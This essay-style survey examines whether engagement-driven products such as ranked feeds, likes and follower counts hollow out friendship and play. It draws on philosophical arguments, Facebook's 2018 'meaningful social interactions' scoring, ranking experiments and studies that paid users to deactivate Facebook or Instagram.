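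Ridge's main example is a woman who enjoys wine with friends but has a high risk of alcoholism. Her ideal life would include an occasional drink. Any single drink is almost certainly harmless, so each evening she has good reason to accept one. But if she always reasons this way, she may become an alcoholic. Ridge compares her successive selves to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly than if nobody does.

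Suppose that each drink gives her 5 units of pleasure that evening but, by raising the risk of addiction, lowers her pleasure by 0.1 units on each of a hundred evenings, including that one. If she counts only tonight, a drink gives her a net 5 − 0.1 = 4.9 units, whatever she does on the other nights. But if she drinks every night, she ends up with 5 − (100 × 0.1) = −5 units each evening, compared with 0 if she never drinks. Over all hundred evenings, each drink takes away 10 units and gives 5, but people rarely add this up while they are drinking.

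She would therefore be better off believing, falsely, that a drink is never worth the risk. Ridge suggests that an app such as Nomo can help her keep believing it. Nomo counts a person's sober time to the minute and issues a virtual chip at each milestone. If the app works, it does so by replacing a subtle judgement about when to drink with a number that goes up. Ridge cautions that people who believe one drink will ruin them may conclude after a single lapse that all is lost, and start binge drinking.

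The argument also applies to friendship. Putting off a call to an old friend for a week does no harm, but doing so every week for two years can end the friendship. Someone who rigidly calls every Sunday, and would feel silly breaking a forty-week run, may keep a friend whom a more thoughtful person would lose.

This argument does little to defend follower counts. The drinker picks the counter because she wants to stay sober, and the number rises only if she does. A social network chooses what its users see counted, and the count can rise without their friendships getting any better. Ridge himself says that gamification is most promising when people adopt it voluntarily to motivate themselves, and he shares the concerns about its use at work. But his argument does refute the broad claim that it is always bad for a person when a crude number dominates her reasoning, so critics have to say what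 is wrong with the particular number.

### If the experience is just as good

Hedonists have the simplest defence of this view. They think that if watching a streamer feels as good as an evening with a friend, and has no worse effects later, the viewer has missed nothing.

The standard reply is Nozick's experience machine, which could supply the feeling of having loving friends without any friends. Most people who hear about it feel they would refuse to plug in for life. Nozick took this to show that people want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of doing so.

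The same conflict arises in a more ordinary case. A woman posts a poem about her late father and gets 200 likes, which comfort her for weeks. All of the likes come from automated accounts, but she never finds out. A hedonist has to say that this was as good for her as if 200 people had been moved by the poem, yet many people would pity her.

The objection to Nozick is that people may refuse the machine because they are attached to the lives they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the question. He asked students to imagine learning that their lives so far had taken place inside a machine, and to choose whether to be disconnected. If people cared above all about contact with reality, nearly everyone should choose to leave. Close to half chose to stay, and most did when reality sounded much worse. Attachment to a familiar life therefore probably explains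 some of the resistance to plugging in, but not all of it, because many students chose to leave without any promise that the real world would be more pleasant.

The thought experiment is also less relevant to these products because the machine deceives its user, whereas a viewer usually knows that the streamer has never heard of him. Nozick also stipulates that the experience is as good as the real thing, which we can't assume about an app. Hedonists compare whole lives, so they have to ask how the viewer would have felt if he had spent the year's evenings differently. If he would have been happier with friends, they will criticize the product as readily as anyone else.

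### Rest and idle pleasure

Critics can make their case too easily by judging every product as an attempt at friendship or play. A nurse who plays a sweet-matching game on her phone on the bus after a night shift may well be getting some rest, even if she gets no friend or achievement from it. Most lists of goods include pleasure, and a harmless pleasure, such as a warm bath, doesn't become fake because it is trivial.

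This defence works best for people who want a break, take one and then stop. It is weaker if the nurse gets off the bus and is still playing at noon, when she had meant to sleep. The pleasure may still be real, but the game has kept her from getting the rest that was supposed to justify playing it.

### How the critics could turn out to be wrong

Defenders sometimes complain that no evidence could ever count against the label "hollow." Suppose two women play an online game together every night, and a critic says they lack real goodwill. Then one loses her job, and the other pays her rent. The critic now says they have never met. They meet and get on well, and he says they still don't share a life. He can keep finding something missing indefinitely, because no one has a complete list of what friendship includes.

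Critics of technology can sometimes fairly add a new condition for friendship, but they should test each one on friendships that nobody disputes. In the same way, banks add security checks to their notes as forgers improve, and the new checks expose forgeries that passed the old ones, but genuine notes still pass. If physical presence is essential, a friend who emigrates and only writes letters stops being a friend, which is a good reason to drop that condition. Requiring that friends reveal things about themselves involuntarily works better, since most close friends have seen each other embarrassed, though it also counts against lifelong correspondents who never met.

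Some defenders also argue in a way that would prevent any pattern of use from showing that a product was bad for its users. If a person uses an app for three hours a day, they say she must value it. If she says she hates it, they reply that her behaviour shows otherwise. If she deletes it, they say she has found something she values more.

A fair test would need a criterion that both sides accept before seeing any results, and a measure of the good other than the stand-in or the user's mood. The stand-in is unsuitable because somebody has been trying to raise it. Mood matters in nearly every theory of well-being, but it can't settle this dispute because a successful counterfeit would also be pleasant.

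To measure friendship, researchers could ask two people separately whether each considers the other a friend, and whether either has helped the other with anything difficult in the past year. They could then reduce a randomly chosen group's use of a product and see whether such relationships become more or less common. If they became less common, the critics would be wrong about that product. For play, researchers could offer a free button that completes the level, or take away the points, and see who still wants to play. Rest needs its own measure, such as how well people sleep or concentrate afterwards, because someone like the nurse on the bus may benefit from a product without making a friend.

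## The view that the wrong target was chosen and a better one would do

Many people who find these products hollow think the same engineers could build good ones if they aimed at something better than engagement. They disagree about why firms chose engagement. Some blame incentives: social networks earn money from advertisers, who pay for attention, so a product that holds people's attention without doing them much good is serving its owners as intended. Others think a company that cared only about its users could still go wrong, because it would infer what users want from their behavior.

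The incentive diagnosis starts from how the companies make money. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, report that Facebook made nearly all of its $86 billion revenue in 2020 by selling users' attention to advertisers. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, describe how, in such a business, the recommender system records a user's wish for meaningful connection as engagement, the company counts it as daily active users, and investors see it as quarterly revenue. This can happen without cynicism, since an engineer may sincerely want to bring friends together but keeps her job by raising a number her manager can report. If this diagnosis is right, a better target won't last unless it also makes money.

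### Why a well-meaning company can still get it wrong

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a company that wants only to make its users happy. They compare it to a party host who sees that a guest has absent-mindedly eaten nearly all the potato chips in a bowl and kindly refills it. The guest was hoping somebody would take the bowl away. Refilling it would probably have been right if it had held salad, but an empty bowl looks the same in both cases.

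Their model divides each user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen and, if it appeals, moves straight on to the next item. The reflective self decides whether to open the app at all, and whether to continue whenever the impulsive self has lost interest. Kleinberg and his co-authors treat the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. Four quantities then determine what happens:

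- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she still wants more.
- *W* is the outside option, meaning what she could have gained in the same time by doing something else.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that she still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. The authors call this moreishness.

A session has two phases. While the reflective self wants more, she gains *v* − *W* from each item, and this phase lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. After that she has had enough, but she can't leave until an item fails to hook her. This takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each costs her *W*. Adding the phases together gives:

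average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the second sum is negative, she doesn't open the app, and both figures are zero.

Suppose that *W* is 1 and *v* is 1.5. The table applies the formulas to five video feeds.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Average session (videos) | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
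| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Too hard to stop | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| More interesting | 0.846 | 0 | 6.5 | 3.25 |

In the second feed, the user watches the five videos she wanted and then 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 more that she didn't. Her sessions are 30% longer, but she gets less than half as much out of them. A company that compares session lengths will choose this feed over the first. It also can't distinguish the second feed from the last, which has the same average session length but gives her more than three times the value.

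In the fourth row, sessions grow longer as the company makes the feed harder to stop watching, until *p* reaches about 0.71 and the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness changes, the feed with the longest sessions gives the user no net value. This would explain why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

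The model doesn't imply that gripping content is bad. If the most gripping videos are also the most enjoyable, users may do best with a feed that is somewhat moreish. Engagement is a good target when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. But engagement can also mislead when users feel no compulsion, as when a company replaces one short instructional video with a long series that teaches the same thing.

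A company couldn't determine which situation it was in from session lengths alone. It could ask people after long and short sessions whether they were glad they had spent the time. It could also suggest a break, which would give people who were staying only out of impulse a chance to leave, while those who still wanted more could carry on.

All this depends on the reflective self being a good judge. The model fits a man who watches streams until two in the morning and wishes he hadn't, but it fails for a woman whose values have changed, because it counts the hours she spends chasing followers as time well spent. A target based on considered preferences would therefore protect people much better from superstimuli than from value capture.

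### Whether users can steer the feed themselves

Users who understand how a feed works can try to train it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the model to ask when this is worth the effort. In one example, a woman wants calm music while she works, but she also likes a singer whose songs distract her. Whenever the app plays him she listens for a long time, so it keeps playing him. She could refuse his songs until the app stops playing them. She would give up some pleasure now in return for better music later.

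Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer's songs are worth 8. Suppose also that so many other listeners prefer the singer that only a firm refusal will change what the app plays for her. Shirali shows that refusing is worthwhile only if she looks more than 10/(10 − 8) = 5 recommendations ahead. If the singer's songs were worth 9, she would have to look more than 10 ahead. A less patient user ends up listening to whatever the app favors. The formula implies that the closer a hollow version of friendship comes to the value of the real thing, the more foresight a person needs to steer away from it.

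A button for showing disinterest makes this easier. If the singer holds her attention twice as long as calm music does, and clicking the button lowers her payoff by 1, she needs to look only 3.5 recommendations ahead instead of 5. This assumes that she clicks and that the app acts on the click. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop where academics met staff from seven large platforms. It reports that the choices people make with such controls agree well with what they say in surveys, but that few people use them. The company's choice of target therefore stays in place for nearly everyone.

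### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook has come closer than most companies to making friendship the target. In January 2018 the head of its News Feed, Adam Mosseri, announced that the feed would favour posts that start conversations, especially between friends and family. *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) gives the examples of a friend seeking advice or asking for trip recommendations. Mosseri promised less content from publishers and businesses, and said Facebook would keep demoting posts that goad people into commenting. Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it. He cited research showing that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with people.

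The company had another reason for the change. Hagey and Horwitz found in the internal documents that comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and that people were writing fewer posts of their own. Staff feared that users would eventually leave.

The engineers had little more than a month to turn "meaningful" into numbers. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the documents, describes how they did it. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also examined experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. They arrived at this scale for the first half of 2018:

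| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz give slightly different figures for replies to invitations. A comment counted as significant if it had about five or more different words. The software then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

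This scoring could favor a hostile comment over a kind one. Under a post about a death in the family, "Thinking of you" is too short to count as significant. "You should be ashamed of yourself" is long enough at six words, so it earns 30 points, or 9 from a stranger, which is still nine times the value of a full-value like. Survey respondents had said that whom they interacted with mattered more than how, and many put little value on having their posts reshared. The closeness multipliers reflected the first preference, but a reshare with a sentence added was still worth 30 likes. The experiments with extra comments showed what gets people to keep posting, which the company badly wanted to know, but that isn't the same as what makes them feel close to anyone.

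Press coverage focused on the "angry" emoji. Merril and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, reported that it had counted for five times as much as a like since 2017. The magazine Reason (2021) objected that the "love" emoji got the same boost and that people clicked it about 26 times as often, 11 billion times a week compared with 429 million for "angry". This fairly corrects the idea that Facebook singled out anger for reward, but comments were worth six times as much as any emoji, and people do most of their arguing in comments.

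By the company's own standards, the change partly worked. The decline in comments slowed, more people used Facebook each day, and users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. It is unclear whether users spent less time there, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent fell, while Metz cites a 2019 internal note that says time in the feed rose. But in repeated surveys by Facebook's data scientists in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse.

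Publishers and politicians had also noticed what the new formula rewarded. The chief executive of BuzzFeed, an online publisher, complained to Facebook that a post listing things white people are "guilty of saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while posts about animals and self-care struggled. One Polish political party estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80%. Neither source is neutral, since BuzzFeed had lost traffic and the party may have wanted to blame someone else for its negative posts. But a Facebook researcher who looked at links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites also found that links with more negative comments got more clicks.

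Facebook then spent three years revising the formula. In spring 2020 it stopped giving posts about politics and health a boost for being likely to spread through long chains of reshares. A manager proposed doing the same for other subjects, and afterwards wrote that Zuckerberg was open to a test but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI stood for meaningful social interactions. That September, staff learned that the "angry" emoji, by then worth 1.5 points, would soon be worth nothing. The team had also considered 0.5, and asked the communications department which number would be easier to defend in public. Cunningham and colleagues note that in 2021 Facebook stopped giving political posts any weight for predicted comments and shares.

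Both diagnoses explain part of this history. The engineers seem to have believed that a long comment was a sign of connection, which is the kind of mistake about users that Kleinberg and his co-authors describe. After the company's researchers documented the mistake, commercial incentives slowed efforts to fix it. By 2020 managers were using "meaningful social interactions" to mean a metric that fixes must not reduce. They also judged that metric by older ones. According to Metz, the ranking team concluded in early 2019 that optimizing for meaningful interactions was no longer an effective way of "growing sessions", and that other content would do it better.

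### Ranking by what people say they want

A more direct approach is to ask people which posts they want to see. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

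The table shows the effect of Twitter's ranking compared with the chronological list. Effects are in standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers for the chronological list varied. An effect of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 moderate.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
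| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred Twitter's choices overall, as defenders of these products can point out, but they wanted the political tweets it chose less than the ones they would have seen without its ranking. Milli and colleagues also built a third list for each person, of the ten tweets out of about twenty that he or she most wanted. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and happier than those in Twitter's ranking, so choosing a better target improved the list, at least in mood.

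However, the third list was not much kinder. It was less hostile mainly because it left out attacks on the reader's own side, which readers had asked to see less of. They were content to keep reading attacks on the other side, and these were about as common as in Twitter's ranking. The researchers could largely avoid this by choosing the less hostile tweet whenever a reader wanted two tweets equally, but that rule comes from the researchers' opinion that hostility is bad, not from anything the readers said. A desire theorist has no obvious reason to prefer the amended list, but someone who thinks goodwill towards others is good in itself does.

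Nobody in this study used the third list as a feed. The researchers drew it from a small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter's algorithm had already selected, and they measured reactions to single tweets on one occasion. Companies that want to run a whole service this way can't ask every user about every post, so they survey a small random sample and train software to predict everyone else's answers. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were already using surveys of this kind. One of them reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' actual answers. Such predictions account for roughly 4% of the variation in those answers (0.2 squared), so a feed ranked by them would only loosely match what users say they want.

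### What happened when feeds changed

Some changes have helped both users and companies. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-like, watch time had fallen 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook ran the reverse experiment, removing some measures of quality from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month they were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

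These results, which Cunningham and colleagues collected from published accounts and leaked documents, count against the strongest version of the incentive diagnosis. A company that plans years ahead has a selfish reason to show people better posts. But platforms usually test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, and over that period the trashy feed would have done better in both comparisons. Part of the problem may therefore be impatience, which a company could correct without giving up advertising. Long-term use is still only another stand-in, however, and the workshop's participants thought that ranking changes seldom affect satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect.

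The largest independent test supports their caution. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues persuaded thousands of people to install a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Of the 9,386 people they analysed, about 2,700 kept their normal feeds and the rest got one of five alternatives. Two of these moved up posts that software rated highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of the two also moved down insults and moral outrage. The other three added reliable news, posts that challenged political stereotypes, or posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.

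Taken together, the new feeds narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other one by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. That gap has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the feeds reversed two or three years of growth. People spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. A firm could probably adopt such a feed without losing much money. But Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, and people with the new feeds reported slightly fewer positive experiences than those whose feeds hadn't changed.

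The experiment reached only desktop computers, so a change to people's phones might do more. It was also meant mainly to reduce political hostility, which it did slightly. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hoped that friendlier posts would leave people better off in general.

The researchers expect a larger effect if a platform adopted these feeds for everyone, because people would then have a reason to write the sort of posts the new ranking favours. But during the experiment, nobody was writing posts to score well with the software that rated compassion. If a good rating brought an audience of millions, Facebook's experience suggests that publishers would soon learn which phrases the software rated as compassionate, much as they had learned which headlines brought comments. A small experiment can show that a measure is accurate today, but not whether it would stay accurate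 once people's incomes depended on it.

### Writing the target in words

Until recently, engineers had to express a feed's objective as a set of weights, but language models now let a company write it in ordinary sentences. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, gave three language models the recommendations that YouTube had generated for 9,848 stretches of viewing by 97 Americans, and asked them to reorder the videos. When told only to match each person's recent viewing, the models produced lists that were more relevant but politically narrower. Two of the three also moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up the list for people who had watched such videos before. When the researchers added instructions to broaden the range of views and demote extreme material, all three models showed much less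 of it, and their lists were still more relevant than YouTube's.

A few sentences can now do what would once have taken a team of engineers months. They also make it obvious that someone has to choose the values. Ghasemian and colleagues had to decide what counted as conspiratorial or extreme, and their two human annotators agreed only moderately. No one watched the rearranged lists, so the study can't show whether people would have appreciated them.

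News publishers have an easier task. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets editors set the mix of subjects readers get. If crime makes up 30% of what the software recommends and the editors want 18%, the method multiplies the probability of each crime story by 18/30, or 0.6, adjusts every other subject in the same way, and rescales the results. On past data from a Danish tabloid, moving towards the editors' mix also made the software slightly better at predicting what people would click. Editors can set such a target because every article is already labelled by subject, whereas Facebook has no comparable label for posts that will bring two people closer.

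Edelman and colleagues think plain text is too loose a way to represent values. A written list can mix slogans and passing tastes with things people care about deeply, and it offers no dependable way to apply them to a new case. They propose "thick models of value", which would record why a person values something and how it fits with her other values. A system with such a model of friendship should be able to distinguish an evening with a friend from an evening spent scrolling past photographs of him. It should also distinguish a change of values that a person would endorse after thinking about it from one produced by outside pressure, which is the distinction that someone worried about value capture needs. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

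Even a platform that recorded people's values perfectly would have to consider where those values came from. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) wants platforms to ask people for their considered preferences, but she also describes a loop in which people's behaviour trains the algorithm and the algorithm's choices then change their behaviour. She thinks exposure to those choices may reshape people's values and their sense of who they are. Someone who has spent ten years on a network that displays follower counts may sincerely say in a survey that she wants help getting more followers. If the company that runs the network gave her this help, it would be serving a preference it had partly created.

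### Whether a better target restored the good

Choosing a different target has clearly changed what people see, often for the better. YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time was an improvement, and demoting trashy videos and political insults did some good too. All these successes concern features that somebody can judge by looking at the post or video.

Friendship is harder to measure because most of it happens where the company can't see it. Two friends who have dinner every week may exchange nothing on Facebook for a year, and people who comment on each other's posts daily may not like each other much. When Facebook tried to measure meaningful interaction, it had to use what its own servers recorded, which people who wanted attention could produce without any friendship. Within a few months, the new measure had become another stand-in for friendship.

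Nguyen would say that this was bound to happen, because large-scale measures leave out local knowledge. For example, Metz reports that Facebook's staff noticed in 2019 that people in Myanmar found the "haha" emoji insulting on posts that weren't jokes, yet it earned the same points there as everywhere else. Language models weaken this argument somewhat. A model that can read a conversation in Burmese might recognize mockery, so a company no longer has to give the same emoji the same value in every country. Whether a model could do this for friendship, and keep doing it while people tried to fool it, remains untested.

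The failure of one formula also doesn't show that every formula would fail. Facebook designed this one in about a month, gave the most weight to the interactions that were easiest to provoke, and held back some fixes its own researchers recommended. People who blame the target can reasonably say that nobody has yet made a serious attempt. But they should also say in advance what would count as a serious attempt, or they could give the same excuse for every failure.

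A serious attempt would at least check whether people's friendships had improved, and Facebook was well placed to do this in 2018. It had just asked 69,000 people which interactions they found meaningful. It could have kept a random group of users on the old feed for a year, then asked people in both groups how many friends they could call on for help.

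## Whether follower counts, likes and ranked feeds leave people with less connection

Economists have run shorter versions of the test that Facebook could have run in 2018. They paid some people to stay off Facebook or Instagram for a few weeks, then compared them with people who stayed on. Reports of the results often conflate mood, loneliness and contact. Mood is how happy, anxious or depressed people feel. Loneliness is the feeling of lacking companionship or being left out. Contact is what people do with their friends, such as going out to dinner.

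Someone who leaves Facebook may feel happier because they spend that time with friends instead, or simply because they no longer read political arguments. Most of the experiments measure only mood, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Paying people to leave

In autumn 2018, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues ran the most useful experiment on social contact, reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019). They asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. About 61% named less than $102. The researchers paid a random subset of this group $102 to deactivate and let the rest use Facebook as usual.

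Leaving freed about an hour a day. The table shows what changed, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of leaving Facebook | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Overall well-being, mostly mood | +0.09 | Yes |
| Less loneliness | +0.03 | No |
| Time with friends and family | +0.16 | Yes |
| Number of friends met in person in the past week | +0.07 | No |
| Time watching television alone | +0.17 | Yes |
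| Time on other solitary offline activities | +0.25 | Yes |

People did see a little more of each other. The activities that increased most were going out to dinner, getting together with friends and spending time with parents, while parties and phone calls to friends hardly changed. This is some support for the critics' claim that the product takes time from friendship. But the increase was only 0.14 points on a five-point scale from "a lot less" time than usual to "a lot more", and solitary activities increased more than social ones.

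Given the margin of error that Allcott and colleagues report, leaving Facebook could plausibly have had any effect from slightly increasing loneliness to reducing it by about 0.11. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect, but not one as big as the improvement in mood. Leaving also made no difference to whether people thought Facebook improved or worsened social lives in general.

Allcott and colleagues found little evidence that Facebook did more good for people who posted and commented than for people who only scrolled. Zuckerberg had suggested otherwise that year.

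Apart from tracking some people's phones, a much larger experiment measured only mood. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) worked with Meta to study 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US presidential election. They offered $150 to a random 27% of users for staying off the platform for six weeks, and $25 to the rest for staying off for just the first week. Meta's researchers took part, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and the company could not block publication.

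Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.060 standard deviations. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, but that result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. On average, these gains were about equal to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram gained more, 0.111, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

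Judging by the phone records, people spent very little of the freed time with friends. Leaving Facebook cut their use of it by 37 minutes a day but cut their total time on apps by only 9. Leaving Instagram cut its use by 20 minutes a day and had no clear effect on the total. People moved to TikTok, YouTube, web browsers and other apps. In 2018, by contrast, people reported spending less time on other apps as well. Phone records are probably more reliable than memory, but these covered only about a quarter of the participants, and they date from autumn 2020, when the pandemic gave people fewer chances to meet friends.

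Participants in the 2020 experiment lost the feed and the public counts but could keep using Messenger and WhatsApp for private conversations, so the experiment came quite close to removing only the parts that critics call hollow. People were slightly happier without those parts, but the researchers did not ask whether participants had lost touch with anybody.

### The dispute over effect sizes

Researchers who doubt that social media does much harm can point out that these numbers are small. They can also cite Hancock and colleagues, who combined 226 correlational studies in 2022 and found almost no overall association between social media use and well-being. Heavier users were somewhat more anxious and depressed, but they also scored higher on social well-being. This doesn't show that social media improved their social well-being, because sociable people may have more reason to use it.

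Correlations have been unreliable evidence on this question. In the 2018 study, the correlation between Facebook use and low well-being suggested an effect almost three times as large as the one measured in the experiment. In the 2020 data, Allcott and colleagues found that correlational estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

Researchers also disagree about the experiments. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 of them in 2024 and found an average effect on mental health of about 0.09 standard deviations, which he could not distinguish from zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, who think social media is a major cause of teenagers' distress, replied that he had mixed very short breaks with breaks of several weeks. People who stop for a day may mostly notice that they miss it. Allcott and colleagues counted only breaks of at least a week.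 The seven earlier experiments that qualified had effects from 0.02 to 0.47, averaging 0.11 when more precise studies got more weight.

The two averages, 0.09 and 0.11, are nearly the same, so the dispute is mainly about how certain the effect is and whether an effect of this size matters. Leaving Facebook in 2020 would have moved a typical person from the 50th percentile of mood to about the 52nd. The benefit was roughly 22% of that from the average psychological treatment, which is reasonable for the little effort it takes to delete an app.

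There is less evidence on loneliness. In *No More FOMO* (2018), Hunt and colleagues studied 143 students and asked some of them to limit Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to ten minutes a day each. After three weeks, these students were less lonely than those who had used the apps as usual. The far larger 2018 experiment found no clear change in loneliness when people gave up Facebook altogether. Perhaps ten minutes is enough to keep up with friends and most of the rest is scrolling, but one small study is weak evidence for that.

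All these experiments removed a few people from a network that everyone else kept using. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin instead studied the arrival of Facebook at American colleges, which happened on different dates in 2004 and 2005. According to Allcott and colleagues, they estimated that it worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Facebook had no news feed then, so a ranking algorithm can't have been responsible. If the estimate is right, giving a whole campus profiles and lists of friends was enough to do some harm.

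### Quitting alone and quitting together

A student who deletes Instagram while all her friends keep it becomes the only one who hasn't heard about Friday night, which wouldn't happen if none of them had Instagram. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, set out to measure the difference between these two situations in experiments with more than 1,000 American college students.

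In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked students to put a price on giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks under three conditions. In the first, the student would leave alone. In the second, the researchers would also offer the other participating students at her university money to leave. In the third, all the participating students would leave together. Students knew that the researchers might act on their choices. The joint departure was to go ahead at any university where the researchers could recruit two-thirds of the students. For Instagram, participants on average thought this had about a 45% chance of happening.

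| Condition | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| She leaves, and others get offers to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants leave, including her | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The 2023 version of the paper gave slightly different averages, which still circulate: $59 and $47 for leaving alone, and payments of $28 and $10 for everyone to leave.

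Together, the first and last rows show the loss from being the only person on campus without an app. The average TikTok user is $24 worse off than she would be if nobody on campus used TikTok, and she would lose another $55 if she alone stopped using it. Being the only one without TikTok is therefore 24 + 55 = $79 worse than being on a campus where nobody has it. Joining recovers $55 of that, so it makes sense for her to use TikTok even though she would be better off if it disappeared. For Instagram, the equivalent loss is 6 + 47 = $53.

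This is strong evidence against Zuckerberg's inference that people use a product more because it is valuable to them. The 2018 Facebook experiment is further evidence against it. The typical user wanted about $100 to leave for four weeks, yet about 80% of those who left agreed that it had been good for them. But after four weeks away, the price they wanted for another four weeks had fallen by only 14% at most.

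Only 5% of the students said they would prefer a world without map apps, so a general dislike of phones or technology companies doesn't fully explain their answers about social media. But the results for TikTok are less clear than the dollar figures suggest. About 60% of its users would pay for a joint four-week break, while only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. Some students may want a month off without wanting to lose the app for good. Just under half of Instagram users would pay for the joint break. Students at American colleges may also feel more pressure to keep up with one another than forty-year-olds do.

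Being trapped on an app is a different complaint from having hollow friendships there. Among Instagram users who wished the app gone, 76% gave the fear of missing out as their main reason for staying, compared with 40% on TikTok. They presumably feared missing real things, such as news about friends, shared jokes and invitations. An app can support good friendships and still leave many of its users worse off than if their friends had arranged everything by text.

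Optimizing the feed for a better target would not remove this pressure, because the pressure comes from everyone else being on the platform. Bursztyn and colleagues favour restricting the design features that make people afraid of being left out. A notification that ten friends are chatting without you might be one such feature, even if all ten are true friends.

### How friends' posts lost their share of the feed

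People spend a small and shrinking share of their time on Facebook and Instagram viewing friends' posts. In January 2025, that share was 17% on Facebook and 7% on Instagram, according to the antitrust ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The court found that it had fallen in two years by almost a quarter on Facebook and by more than a third on Instagram, which implies roughly 22% and 11% in early 2023. Over the same period, the share of time spent on Reels, short videos by strangers that an algorithm selects, more than doubled on Facebook and more than tripled on Instagram.

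Friends' share fell as the recommendation software improved, but several other things were changing too. Smartphones made group chats easy. Faster networks let people watch videos anywhere, and many turned out to be happy watching strangers on TikTok. Facebook friend lists filled up with half-forgotten classmates, and posting in public went out of fashion. An internal Instagram presentation called it "unlikely" that ranking explained the decline, since people were posting less and the company was running out of friends' posts to show. Meta had an interest in that conclusion because it was defending itself against the charge that it had neglected friends, but the presentation was prepared in the ordinary course of business, not by its lawyers.

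A less redacted version of the ruling, filed in December 2025, shows that Meta's experiments mostly measured time spent on its apps, as Pixel Envy had suspected. In one experiment, Facebook showed some users 20% more content from friends and others 20% less, and the time they spent on Facebook barely changed. In another, Instagram withheld Reels from a random group. Users who had Reels spent almost 50% more time on the app, opened it over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it.

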